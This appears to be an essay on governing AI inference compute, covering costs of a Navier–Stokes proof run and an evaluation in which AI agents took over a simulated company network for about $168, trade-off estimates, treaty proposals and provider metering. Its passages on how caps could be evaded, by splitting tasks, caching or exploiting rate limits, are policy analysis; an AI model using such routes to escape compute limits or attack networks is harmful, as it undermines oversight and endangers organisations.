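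Nobody knows whether a smaller run would have succeeded. OpenAI reported one success at one budget, with no trial of 1,000 agents for comparison. A luckier or better-organized search might find the same proof with a tenth of the 10^22 FLOP. OpenAI also used 170 billion tokens on the other problems and announced no solution to another Millennium problem. That is only weak evidence that compute was not enough by itself, because OpenAI took agents off those problems early.

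It is just as hard to tell how much the model contributed. OpenAI launched the effort partly because the new model's test results had jumped, and it switched to a further-trained version partway through. It did not report giving GPT-6 Astra the same problem and budget. Outside knowledge, which a measure of compute would not capture, may also have helped. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had been working on closely related questions. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products improved the model.

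### A network break-in for $168

The UK AI Security Institute tests hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over without human help. The hardest is Zero Energy, which the Institute's team describes in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) as a company network that had passed a security design review and contained no deliberately planted way in. According to the Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models took over the network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never took it over. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

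The conditions favoured the models. The Institute switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the designers had intended. An attack on a real company with active defenders would probably cost more than $168, and it might fail. The $168 is still the best available figure for what a capable model needs to spend when it faces few obstacles.

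Converting the cost to FLOP requires some guesswork. If GPT-6.2 Astra cost the same as its predecessor, about $50 per million output tokens, $168 would buy at most 3.4 million output tokens. But hacking agents mostly reread their own context, which costs far less per token than output. The Institute paid about $85 for 100 million tokens on an older range with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to the technology news site The Decoder. At that rate, $168 would buy about 200 million tokens. The table uses both token counts and assumes 100 billion active parameters for every model, which is certainly wrong for some of them.

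| Run | Tokens | Rough FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| o3, one puzzle, smaller budget | 335,000 | 7×10^16 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median break-in | 3.4 million to 200 million | 7×10^17 to 4×10^19 |
| o3, one puzzle, larger budget | 57 million | 1×10^19 |
| Euler result | about 740 million written | 1.5×10^20 |
| Navier–Stokes proof | 130 billion written | 2.6×10^22 |

The proof took at least several hundred times as much compute as the median break-in, and perhaps tens of thousands of times as much. Running o3 on one puzzle at its larger budget cost 27 times as much as the break-in. A cap designed around the most expensive runs would therefore not restrict the break-in, which has the most obvious potential for harm.

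Even a much lower cap, set at the median cost of $168, would have let about half the runs finish. If each new attempt counted as a new task, an attacker with a 50% chance per attempt would succeed within three attempts seven times out of eight. Stopping the quickest run would have required a cap below $50, but an agent could plausibly spend that much on an afternoon of legitimate programming.

### Larger budgets or better models

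The AI Security Institute's other tests make it easier to separate the effect of the model from that of the budget, because the Institute has run several models at the same budgets. Its earlier range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. In spring 2026, the Institute reported that with up to 100 million tokens per run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in three of ten runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Since the token limit was the same, the difference came from the models. At Mythos Preview's success rate, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

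*More compute, more capability*, from the AI Security Institute, reported that raising the usual token limits changed both how capable agents appeared and how hard a task they could solve. According to The Decoder's summary, success rates across seven benchmarks rose by as much as 25%, most noticeably in hacking and software development, and newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. A cap would therefore hold back the newest models most, at least on tasks they cannot already finish with little compute.

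Models have also improved quickly without any increase in budget. The Institute measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that the model can complete at a given reliability. In February 2026, it estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, as Help Net Security reported in *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, the horizon grows nearly sixfold in a year. Every model in the estimate had the same limit of 2.5 million tokens.

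Past results are a poor guide to which tasks a new model will complete within a compute cap. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* examines agents on 107 tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run and finds that new models can complete additional tasks that are hard to predict from older models. GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly completed The Last Ones, as The Decoder reported, but it failed every attempt at Zero Energy. A regulator who set a cap based on those results might have concluded that such a network was safe at the budget tested, but GPT-6.2 Astra later broke into Zero Energy in all 12 attempts.

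## How much training compute a given amount of inference can replace

A small model given more inference compute can match a larger model given less, so a developer can stay under a training threshold and recover capability later. How much capability the developer can recover depends on the factor by which inference compute must rise to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute.

In an early measurement, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) compared programs that played the board game Hex, varying how much each was trained and how far it searched before it moved. A program with ten times more training needed about 15 times less search to play equally well. The relationship was a straight line on logarithmic scales until the search had shrunk to a single position and could not be reduced further.

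### The first estimates for language models

Most later estimates go back to *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, which Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson published at the research organisation Epoch AI in July 2023. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their figures for each technique. Repeated attempts had the widest range when answers were easy to check, with up to six orders of magnitude of inference compute replacing three of training compute. When answers were hard to check, at most 1.45 orders of inference could replace one of training. Villalobos and Atkinson had no figure for written-out reasoning, the method that today's reasoning models use. Their rule of thumb was that each technique saves about one order of magnitude of compute in either training or inference and adds somewhat more than one to the other. Developers can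 often combine techniques to extend the range.

The best balance between training and inference compute depends on how much the model will be used. If training with ten times more compute cuts the inference compute needed for each task tenfold, total compute is lowest when training and all later inference use the same amount. A company with millions of users therefore gains by training more and using less compute on each request. An operator who needs a single hard task done gains by training less and using more compute on the task. Training with 10^23 FLOP and using 10^19 on the task takes about a tenth of the total compute of training with 10^24 and using 10^18. A per-task cap would block this approach, and a training threshold would encourage it.

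### Adding inference to the training total

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) used these estimates in a proposal for regulators, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. They estimate that two to three extra orders of magnitude of inference compute usually save about two orders of magnitude of training compute, after which capabilities level off. In mathematics and coding, five to six extra orders of magnitude of inference save three to four of training. On one benchmark they cite, ten times as many samples helped about as much as five times the training compute. They acknowledge that the experiments behind such estimates were not designed to measure savings in training compute.

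One proposed rule starts from a "compute-optimal" amount of inference for a model of a given training compute. The regulator counts how many orders of magnitude the developer has gone above that amount, converts them into orders of magnitude of training compute, and adds those to the model's total, so each order added multiplies the total by ten. Adding the inference FLOP directly would barely change the total, because 10^15 FLOP of inference is negligible next to 10^24 FLOP of training.

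Pistillo and Villalobos give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, whose compute-optimal inference is about 10^11 FLOP. The developer uses 10^15 FLOP instead, which they count as three extra orders of magnitude of inference, equivalent to about two of training. The adjusted total is 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Going from 10^11 to 10^15 is an increase of four orders of magnitude, not three. The error doesn't change the result in the EU, because the model exceeds the threshold even with the lower count. It could have mattered under the revoked US order, which applied above 10^26, because the example comes to exactly 10^26.

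The 10^11 FLOP baseline is a more serious problem, because Pistillo and Villalobos define inference compute as the compute for one request, and 10^11 FLOP is roughly the compute for one token. A common rule for compute-optimal training is 20 tokens of data per parameter, or D = 20N. The 6ND formula then gives 120N², so 10^24 FLOP of training compute is enough for a model with about 91 billion parameters. By the 2N rule, that model uses about 1.8×10^11 FLOP per token.

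An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens, about a page and a half, takes 1.8×10^14 FLOP, three orders of magnitude above the one-token baseline. Applied literally, the rule would treat a model that wrote such an answer as if it had been trained with two orders of magnitude more compute. The same would happen to any model, because 1,000 tokens always take a thousand times as much compute as one. Every model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP would then cross the EU threshold in normal use, and Pistillo and Villalobos counted hundreds of such models at the time. The 10^15 FLOP in their example, which they present as heavy use, is enough for about 5,500 tokens.

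### What a repaired rule would need

A repaired rule would have to compare similar quantities, such as the compute for a whole task and the compute for an ordinary answer. With a baseline of 1,000 tokens, the 10^15 FLOP in the example is less than 10 times the baseline, so at the rates Pistillo and Villalobos give, the model would stay below 10^25 FLOP. It would need 10 to 100 times the baseline, or 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, to exceed that threshold. That is a small amount, since even o3's smaller budget for one puzzle in 2024 was well above it.

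The rule would also need to account for the model's actual size, because the square-root relationship between training compute and cost per token holds only for compute-optimal training, which developers have moved away from. If a developer spends the same 10^24 FLOP training a model with 20 billion parameters on more data, 10^15 FLOP is enough to generate 25,000 tokens instead of 5,500.

A developer who expects heavy inference should train a much smaller model on far more data than the usual rule recommends, according to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026). They fitted a joint model of training and repeated sampling to 106 small language models, then looked for the best model under a fixed inference budget, which gives a smaller model more attempts. The compute-optimal baseline used to judge inference therefore depends on the amount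 of inference.

Even with those fixes, the adjusted total would depend on both the model and how someone uses it. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) raises this as a basic objection, because including inference turns a threshold meant to identify dangerous systems into one that has to identify dangerous uses. A developer could release a model below the threshold, and a customer could run enough inference the next day to exceed it. The rule would have to specify which of them is then responsible for the safety tests.

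### A weighted sum

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest a simpler measure, which they call "straightforward, albeit imperfect":

**score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)**

With logarithms to base 10, each term counts orders of magnitude. The regulator builds an ordinary amount of inference into the cut-off, so the measure needs no separate baseline. But Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give neither a cut-off nor values for the weights a and b. Forethought suggests weights of 1 and 0.7, based on estimates that a tenfold increase in inference is worth between 0.5 and 1 order of magnitude of pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training). With those weights, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given four extra orders of magnitude of inference would perform about as well as one trained with 10^27 FLOP.

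The weights used in the score can determine which system exceeds a regulator's cut-off. In the invented case below, System A is a large model that answers briefly, and System B is a smaller model that works for a long time. The cut-off is the score of a system trained with 10^25 FLOP that uses 3×10^16 FLOP per task. The weight a is 1 throughout.

| | Training FLOP | Inference FLOP per task | Score if b = 0.5 | Score if b = 0.8 |
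|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10^26 | 10^15 | 33.5 (regulated) | 38.0 (exempt) |
| Cut-off | 10^25 | 3×10^16 | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| System B | 10^24 | 10^18 | 33.0 (exempt) | 38.4 (regulated) |

Both values of b are within the range Forethought reports, so existing evidence isn't enough to determine which of the two systems the law should cover.

The formula also assumes that more inference compute can always make up for less training compute. By this formula, with b at 0.8, a tiny model trained with 10^20 FLOP would match System B if its operator spent 10^23 FLOP on the task. Nothing suggests that it would perform as well, and repeated attempts did not improve the Pythia models' results on competitive programming.

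One of the formulas that Roberts and colleagues fitted does have a limit. For a model with N parameters, D tokens of training data and k attempts, it is:

**loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ**

The loss is lower when the model is more likely to get at least one attempt right. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. More attempts shrink only the last term, which starts at G and can't fall below zero. If a small model's size and data leave its loss more than G above a larger model's, no number of attempts will close the gap.

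That shape is more believable than a straight line, though the evidence for it comes from models with fewer than a billion parameters on eight simple tasks. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026) adds that the analysis measures coverage and doesn't count all the compute needed to find the right answer.

### Measurements on reasoning models

The most direct recent estimate is in Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), which groups public test results by the models' estimated training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the group with about 10^25 FLOP of training needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while the group with a tenth of that training needed 1.6 million. The paper reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 14, which is 1.2 orders.

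The comparison is also in tokens, and a smaller model uses less compute per token. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, each token from the less-trained group takes about a third as much compute, and the gap in FLOP is only four- or fivefold. Replacing training compute would then take much less inference compute than the published figure implies. The estimate is rough either way, because each group mixes models from different developers and outsiders had to estimate the training compute of most closed models.

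The same analysis makes a cleaner comparison between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as many points as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more. A rate measured on tau2-bench would therefore greatly overstate how much extra inference helps the smaller model on SciCode.

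Ruiloba Portilla also found that models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens, and that scores levelled off in every period examined. This counts against the idea that inference could lift a 10^24 model to the level of a 10^27 one. But the data cover only single runs of each test, not repeated attempts with a checker, the technique for which Villalobos and Atkinson found the widest range.

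The rate also depends on the kind of training. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord studied the charts OpenAI published for its reasoning models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times more inference raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. For pre-training, Ord relies on the older estimates, which equate a 100-fold increase in pre-training with about 1,000 times more inference.

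Reinforcement learning looks inefficient on those figures, but it can make up a very small share of a model's total training compute. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. This 9% increase produces a gain equivalent to using about three times as much inference. A formula based on total training compute would barely account for that gain.

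Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the evidence thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its original chart, and in smaller experiments a better learning algorithm more than doubled the slope. It also points out that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do some tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference, so inference could not have replaced training compute for those tasks.

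### Whether one rate can hold

The table converts the published estimates to a common form.

| Estimate | Setting | Inference needed to replace a tenfold cut in training |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex | 15 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Repeated attempts, cheap checker | 100 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Repeated attempts, expensive checker | 28 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | General capabilities | 10 to 32 times |
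| Pistillo and Villalobos | Mathematics and coding | 18 to 100 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Science questions | 14 times in tokens, perhaps 4 or 5 in FLOP |
| Ord | Mathematics, reinforcement learning only | 3 times |

These estimates are not independent, since Pistillo and Villalobos drew on the 2023 work, but they still differ more than thirtyfold. The table also leaves out tasks such as HealthBench, where extra inference hardly helped the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested and so could replace very little training. In the mathematical model in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), extra attempts help more than extra training when the task is easy enough and the scoring is good, but that advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

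Emadi reviewed the research up to September 2026 and found no common exponent for converting between training and inference compute. A single conversion rate set in law would therefore be wrong for most tasks, and the error would grow with the gap in training compute. Suppose a regulator wants to stop a model trained with 10^24 FLOP from matching one trained with 10^26. If each tenfold cut in training compute takes ten times more inference to offset, the cap must be below 100 times the ordinary amount of inference. If each tenfold cut takes 100 times more, a cap just below 10,000 times the ordinary amount would be enough.

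## What has been proposed, from counting inference to limiting its speed

Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2025, comes closer to a per-task cap than any law in force or any of the treaty drafts described below. Its chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes limiting the total computation behind any AI output to 10^27 FLOP and the speed of any AI system to 10^20 FLOP per second, though governments could adjust both numbers later. Other proposals would restrict the training of new models but leave the use of existing ones alone or even expand it.

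### Counting everything behind an output

The essay's *Appendixes* define what counts. They start from the "compute causal graph" of an output, which is the set of all digital computations whose results, if different, could have changed that output. It includes the model's inference, its training and the preparation of its data. If another AI model produced some of the input, the count continues back through the computations behind that input, and stops only where a person made a significant change. Doubtful cases count. Three measures follow from this:

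- Training Compute is all the computation in the causal graph of a neural network, including data preparation and fine-tuning.
- Output Compute is all the computation in the causal graph of one output, including the Training Compute of every network that contributed to it.
- Inference Compute Rate is the computation used to produce the next output in a series, divided by the time between the two outputs.

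These definitions include some compute that a simple count of training would miss. If a developer trains a small model on text written by a large one that took 5×10^26 FLOP to train, everything the small model writes has an Output Compute above 5×10^26 FLOP. The 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run would also share one total, at least within each group, because their work depended on each other's messages, so an operator could not escape the limit by calling each agent's work a separate task.

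The cut-off at a human change is harder to apply. If a developer trains several models and a person discards all but one, the compute used to train the others doesn't count, whereas the EU's guidelines count the compute for discarded synthetic data. By the same logic, a person who picked the best of a thousand proofs might exempt the compute spent on the other 999, while an automatic checker that picked the same proof would not. The definition can also greatly overcount, because a web page that a model wrote and nobody edited would add that model's training compute to the total of every later model trained on the page. Aguirre would leave such details to a standards organization.

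### What these limits would allow

Training would use most of the 10^27 FLOP. A model trained with 9×10^26 FLOP would have 10^26 left for any one output, which is ten times the EU's training threshold and about 3,800 times the writing-only estimate for the Navier–Stokes proof. The limit would rarely restrict inference unless the developer had trained the model almost up to 10^27. Pistillo and Villalobos tried to avoid this problem by converting inference into training compute before adding it.

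The essay also gives two versions of the cap on total compute. The chapter applies 10^27 FLOP to all the compute behind an output, but the appendixes apply it only to training when they describe how governments could introduce the limits and which systems they would ban. Under the narrower version, a system could use any amount of inference on a task as long as it stayed within the speed limit.

10^20 FLOP per second is roughly the combined top speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which were common when Aguirre wrote. At that speed, a system would take about 116 days to use 10^27 FLOP. A model with 100 billion active parameters running at the same speed could generate 500 million tokens per second, enough for 5 million agents generating 100 tokens per second each.

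The Navier–Stokes run would have run at about 1/500 of the speed limit if each of its 10,000 agents ran at 100 tokens per second, and the published token count implies about 1/1,200. Even the highest earlier estimate of its compute implies about 8×10^19 FLOP per second, which is still within the limit. A system running at the full permitted speed could do the writing-only computation in less than five minutes.

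Aguirre's limit for a single system is high even compared with the compute a whole company uses to answer requests. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, estimate that an average request to a model with half a trillion parameters takes about 8×10^14 FLOP, and that OpenAI handled 2.5 billion requests a day. At that rate, OpenAI would average 2.3×10^19 FLOP per second, about a quarter of Aguirre's limit.

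### Why Aguirre wants hard limits

Aguirre wants to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and argues that an international ban needs clear limits that are easy to check. Compute suits this because it is measurable, expensive and scarce, and only a few companies make the chips. Aguirre compares it to enriched uranium, with the advantage that chips can have built-in security features. Companies would report the compute of any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. They would start with quarterly estimates and eventually attach a cryptographically certified figure to each output.

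Aguirre acknowledges that compute is a rough guide to risk, so he expects that only a quite low limit could prevent human-level AI from causing serious disruption. The plan therefore adds strict liability for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, along with licensing based on evidence of safety. A developer could avoid the strict liability by using no more than a tenth of the compute the limits allow.

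Aguirre also concedes that people will object to the surveillance, and that better algorithms may require lowering the limits or make them irrelevant. Faster chips would bring smaller and smaller clusters under the rules. By the essay's figures, 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s reach 10^18 FLOP per second, so the 10^20 limit would already apply to about 10,000 B200s, worth roughly $500 million.

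### Treaty drafts with numbers

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify compute thresholds. Besides Aguirre's, these are *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Building the Pause Button* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, and a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The comparison treats Aguirre's 10^27 as a training limit.

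| Proposal | Banned above (total FLOP) | Banned above (FLOP per second) | Licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 | 10^20 | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^19 | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP per second |
| *Building the Pause Button* | 10^25 | none | none |
| MIRI's draft | 10^24 | none | 10^22 FLOP, or clusters above 16 H100s |

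None of the four proposals limits inference compute per task. *A Narrow Path*, which Aguirre also endorses, has the stricter speed limits, and the Navier–Stokes run would probably have needed a licence under its rules. The run's estimated speed, counting only writing, is just under 10^17 FLOP per second, but chips generating text work well below their top speed, so the cluster's rated speed was probably higher.

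Lower speed limits are harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most facilities with about 10,000 H100s, the size *A Narrow Path* would ban, as long as nobody tries to hide them. A cluster at the licensing threshold in *A Narrow Path* would have about 100 H100s, which fit in a 12-metre container that gives little outward sign of its contents.

### Stopping training and leaving inference running

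MIRI's draft treaty restricts training much more than Aguirre's proposal does, but it hardly restricts inference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 required, and more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model. Governments would move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared facility, where inspectors would check what the chips were doing.

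Operators could keep running the models they already had, including the 50 to 100 that developers had trained above the new ceiling by mid-2025, with no limit on compute per task. The treaty's technical body could limit the speed of chips or the connections between them, but only to help inspectors tell permitted inference from secret training or other banned work. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* also relies on a difference between inference and training. It suggests slowing the cables between server racks from about 400 gigabytes per second to ordinary internet speeds, because agents that only output text could keep working over slow connections while large training runs could not.

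The draft treaty restricts research into better algorithms, and its notes include algorithms for inference. But its definition of methods for creating frontier models excludes techniques that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. It is therefore unclear whether designing a better scaffold would break the treaty.

Scher and colleagues chose this approach partly because checking that nobody is creating a new model is easier than checking that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work. They wanted to act before anyone trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when run. Once such a model exists, they write, governments would also have to control inference, using more invasive means. In August 2025, they judged that existing models could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence.

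That judgement is harder to defend after 2026. Models have since solved a Millennium Prize Problem and broken into a network that had passed a security review, so a treaty that froze AI at today's level would preserve much more capable models than those MIRI had in mind when drafting. The exemption for small clusters also matters more. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP of training. At that rate, the same chips could match the writing-only estimate for the Navier–Stokes run in 19 days and the high estimate for the Zero Energy break-in in 42 minutes. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training, so the real times would be longer. The owner would also need the model's weights, which the developers of the strongest models do not release.

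### Moving compute to customers

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, would have companies run inference with compute they might otherwise spend on research. Its proposals followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of AI progress. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets out several options. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers.

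A less drastic option would require a company to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including training better models in private. The company would have to publish the code and results of its safety research, with limited exceptions. Auditors would then not need to decide what counts as safety research, since a company gains less from advances it has to share.

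Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turned the idea into a cap on research. Companies could use no more than a fixed share of their compute for research that makes models more capable. They would log their workloads and publish the totals, and independent auditors would check them. In the paper's example, a company cuts its research share from 64% to 19%, and the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast progress driven by AI doing AI research, by about a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to agree on something more lasting, such as MIRI's treaty.

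Because the rule caps research's share of compute rather than the amount, a company that cut research from 64% to 15% would be back to its original amount of research compute once its total compute had grown a little over fourfold. The rule also doesn't limit how much compute one customer can spend on one task, and customers would have far more compute available to buy.

The plan does limit some inference, depending on its purpose. Compute that a company uses to run coding agents that help train its next model counts as capabilities research, while the same number of FLOP sold to an outside customer counts as serving customers. Lifland and colleagues suggest another restriction based on purpose, under which companies could use a model for AI research only after a delay, perhaps nine months after its training ends. This would limit which model a company can use on a research task but not how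 much compute it may spend.

### Two different fears

Aguirre's speed limit is a precaution against what a very capable system could do with enormous compute. MIRI and the AI Futures Project are more worried that today's systems will help build stronger ones, and they would accept a lot of inference if AI development slowed. The disagreement is partly about emphasis, since Aguirre also wants to cap training, and MIRI accepts that dangerous models would require controls on inference.

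The AI Security Institute's hacking tests are a reason to concentrate on new models. If a new model can do for $168 what its predecessor could not do at all, delaying the new model does more than cutting the old one's budget. But once the new model is on sale, a rule that moves compute to customers does not stop a customer from misusing the model. Aguirre's speed limit wouldn't stop that customer either, because a break-in needs so little compute.

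Automated AI research makes the two fears harder to separate, because when agents design the next model, their inference is part of making it. Aguirre would count the agents' computation in the new model's total, unless a person had significantly changed the agents' work before anyone used it. The AI Futures Project would count it against the company's research share. Both approaches require someone to know what the agents were working on, which can't be determined from the number of FLOP alone.

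### Yearly allowances and declared budgets

Bornstein and Bedi propose an annual limit on each large company's inference, to reduce emissions and help smaller competitors. Training would be exempt. Companies would receive free allowances, which they could save or sell, and pay heavy penalties for exceeding them. The formula works out as:

**permitted FLOP = recent FLOP × (benchmark energy per FLOP ÷ the company's energy per FLOP) × an adjustment factor**

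With an adjustment factor of 1, a company that uses 20% less energy per FLOP than the benchmark could perform 25% more FLOP than it had recently performed. A company that doubled its business would eventually get twice the allowance, so the scheme would not hold total inference at a fixed level. It also would not stop a company from using its whole allowance on one task.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies in their model use less compute under the scheme. The reduction depends on the price of allowances, which they assume, and not on how many allowances a company receives. If an allowance costs as much as the computation, and doubling the compute halves an AI model's error, a company would use 29% less compute. Their model therefore shows the effect of making inference more expensive, as a tax would.

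Other proposals would have companies disclose inference budgets without limiting them. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for a single model call, and test for dangerous abilities at that budget. Caparelli Piochi notes that a per-call figure gives little indication of the compute a whole task may use, because an agent may make hundreds of calls.

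The usage limits companies already place on customers are closer to a working cap. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restrict how much each customer can use their models over a given period, and that OpenAI's limits include tokens per minute and per day. These limits apply to a customer's total use rather than to each task. A government could build on them, but Ansari concluded in an earlier paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), that nobody had yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference compute.

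### Regulating companies instead of compute

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should apply to the large companies that build advanced AI, whichever models they build. The trigger might be a company's yearly spending on AI research or compute. They estimate this would cover five to ten firms in the United States. Regulators could then examine everything those firms do, including how they protect new algorithms and guard against sabotage by employees.

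Ball and Ramakrishnan argue against compute thresholds partly because of inference. California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, failed in September 2024. OpenAI's first reasoning models came out about the same time. The smaller one, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. They also doubt that legislators can keep defining training compute clearly. If models learn continuously while customers use them, for example, the law might have to count all the compute that runs them as training.

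With a spending trigger, a regulator could check a company's accounts instead of deciding which FLOP counted as training. California's later law, Senate Bill 53, partly took this approach with its revenue test. A company-based rule could also cover internal projects like the Navier–Stokes run.

The trigger determines who must follow the rules, and Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what the rules require. Legislators could require the covered companies to report their largest inference runs, or to cap what each customer spends on a task. Without such a rule, the law would affect a customer who buys $168 of compute only through whatever safeguards the company chose to apply. It would not apply at all to someone running an open-weight model on their own chips, unless they spent enough to trigger it.

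## How inference compute can be metered and limited

Commercial providers already measure most of what a per-task cap would need, because they charge for it. Turning their records into a legal limit is harder, since the computation needed to process a token varies widely between models. An operator with a reason to cheat can also keep false records, or none.

### One request through a commercial provider

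Suppose a programmer's agent sends a model 20,000 tokens of code and error messages. The provider processed 15,000 of them for an earlier request and still has the intermediate results in its cache. The model processes the other 5,000, then generates 8,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer. The programmer sees the answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning.

The provider sends a usage record with each answer. In the provider documentation that Ansari saved in May 2026, Anthropic's record has separate counts for input, output, cache-write, cache-read, and reasoning tokens. OpenAI and Google return similar counts. Amazon's Bedrock service, which offers other companies' models, passes on their figures and adds its own billing data. A regulator who wanted token counts for every request could get them from these companies without new equipment.

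The provider calculates the bill from the recorded token counts. Reasoning tokens count as output, which costs more per token than input, and input tokens read from the cache cost much less than new ones. At GPT-6 Astra's price of about $50 per million output tokens, the programmer would pay 45 cents for the output, including 40 cents for the reasoning.

The provider also checks each request against the customer's rate limits. In May 2026, Anthropic's first tier allowed 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens per minute, and its fourth tier allowed 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens per minute. A customer who exceeds the limit gets an error message with a time to retry, so the limit delays a job without ending it. The high estimate for the Zero Energy break-in was 200 million tokens, nearly all of them input. Even if every reread token counted towards the limit, a first-tier customer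 could send that many in less than five days, and a fourth-tier customer could do so in 20 minutes.

Other settings come closer to a budget. Google lets customers choose how much its Gemini 3 models reason, from minimal to high, and Anthropic lets them set a spending limit for each workspace, a subdivision of the customer's account. A customer who gave each task its own workspace would come close to having a per-task cap. A scaffold can also add up the usage records and stop the agent at a chosen total, much as the AI Security Institute limits tokens in its tests.

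All of this works when the person who sets the budget wants the task to stop when the budget runs out. A legal cap would have to work against customers who want to continue, and the provider receives only a stream of requests that aren't labeled by task. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist are fairly hopeful that cloud companies could detect customers who split up work to avoid regulation.

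The contents of requests would help link them, but providers don't keep them for long. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep nothing. Google keeps its logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain highly capable models. An inspector who asked about a task from last year might find little more than the bills.

### From tokens to FLOP

Anyone who knows N, the number of active parameters, can use the 2N rule to convert tokens into FLOP, but companies with closed models usually keep that number secret. A cap of 10 million tokens would allow 2×10^17 FLOP on a model with 10 billion active parameters and 2×10^19 on a model with a trillion, so an outsider's estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

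The compute a model needs per token depends on how many parameters it uses for each token, which can be far fewer than its total. A mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters might use only 50 billion of them for each token. It would then need about 10^11 FLOP per token, a twentieth of what it would need if it used them all. Models also split text into tokens differently, so the same document can have different token counts in two models.

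Caching causes a larger problem for agents. The 100-step agent described earlier sends about 5 million input tokens, but with caching the model processes only about 100,000 of them from scratch. A cap of 1 million tokens would stop this agent after 44 steps if cached tokens counted in full, but would let it finish if they didn't count. A cached token should count as a fraction of a new one, because attention still has to compare each new token with the cached ones.

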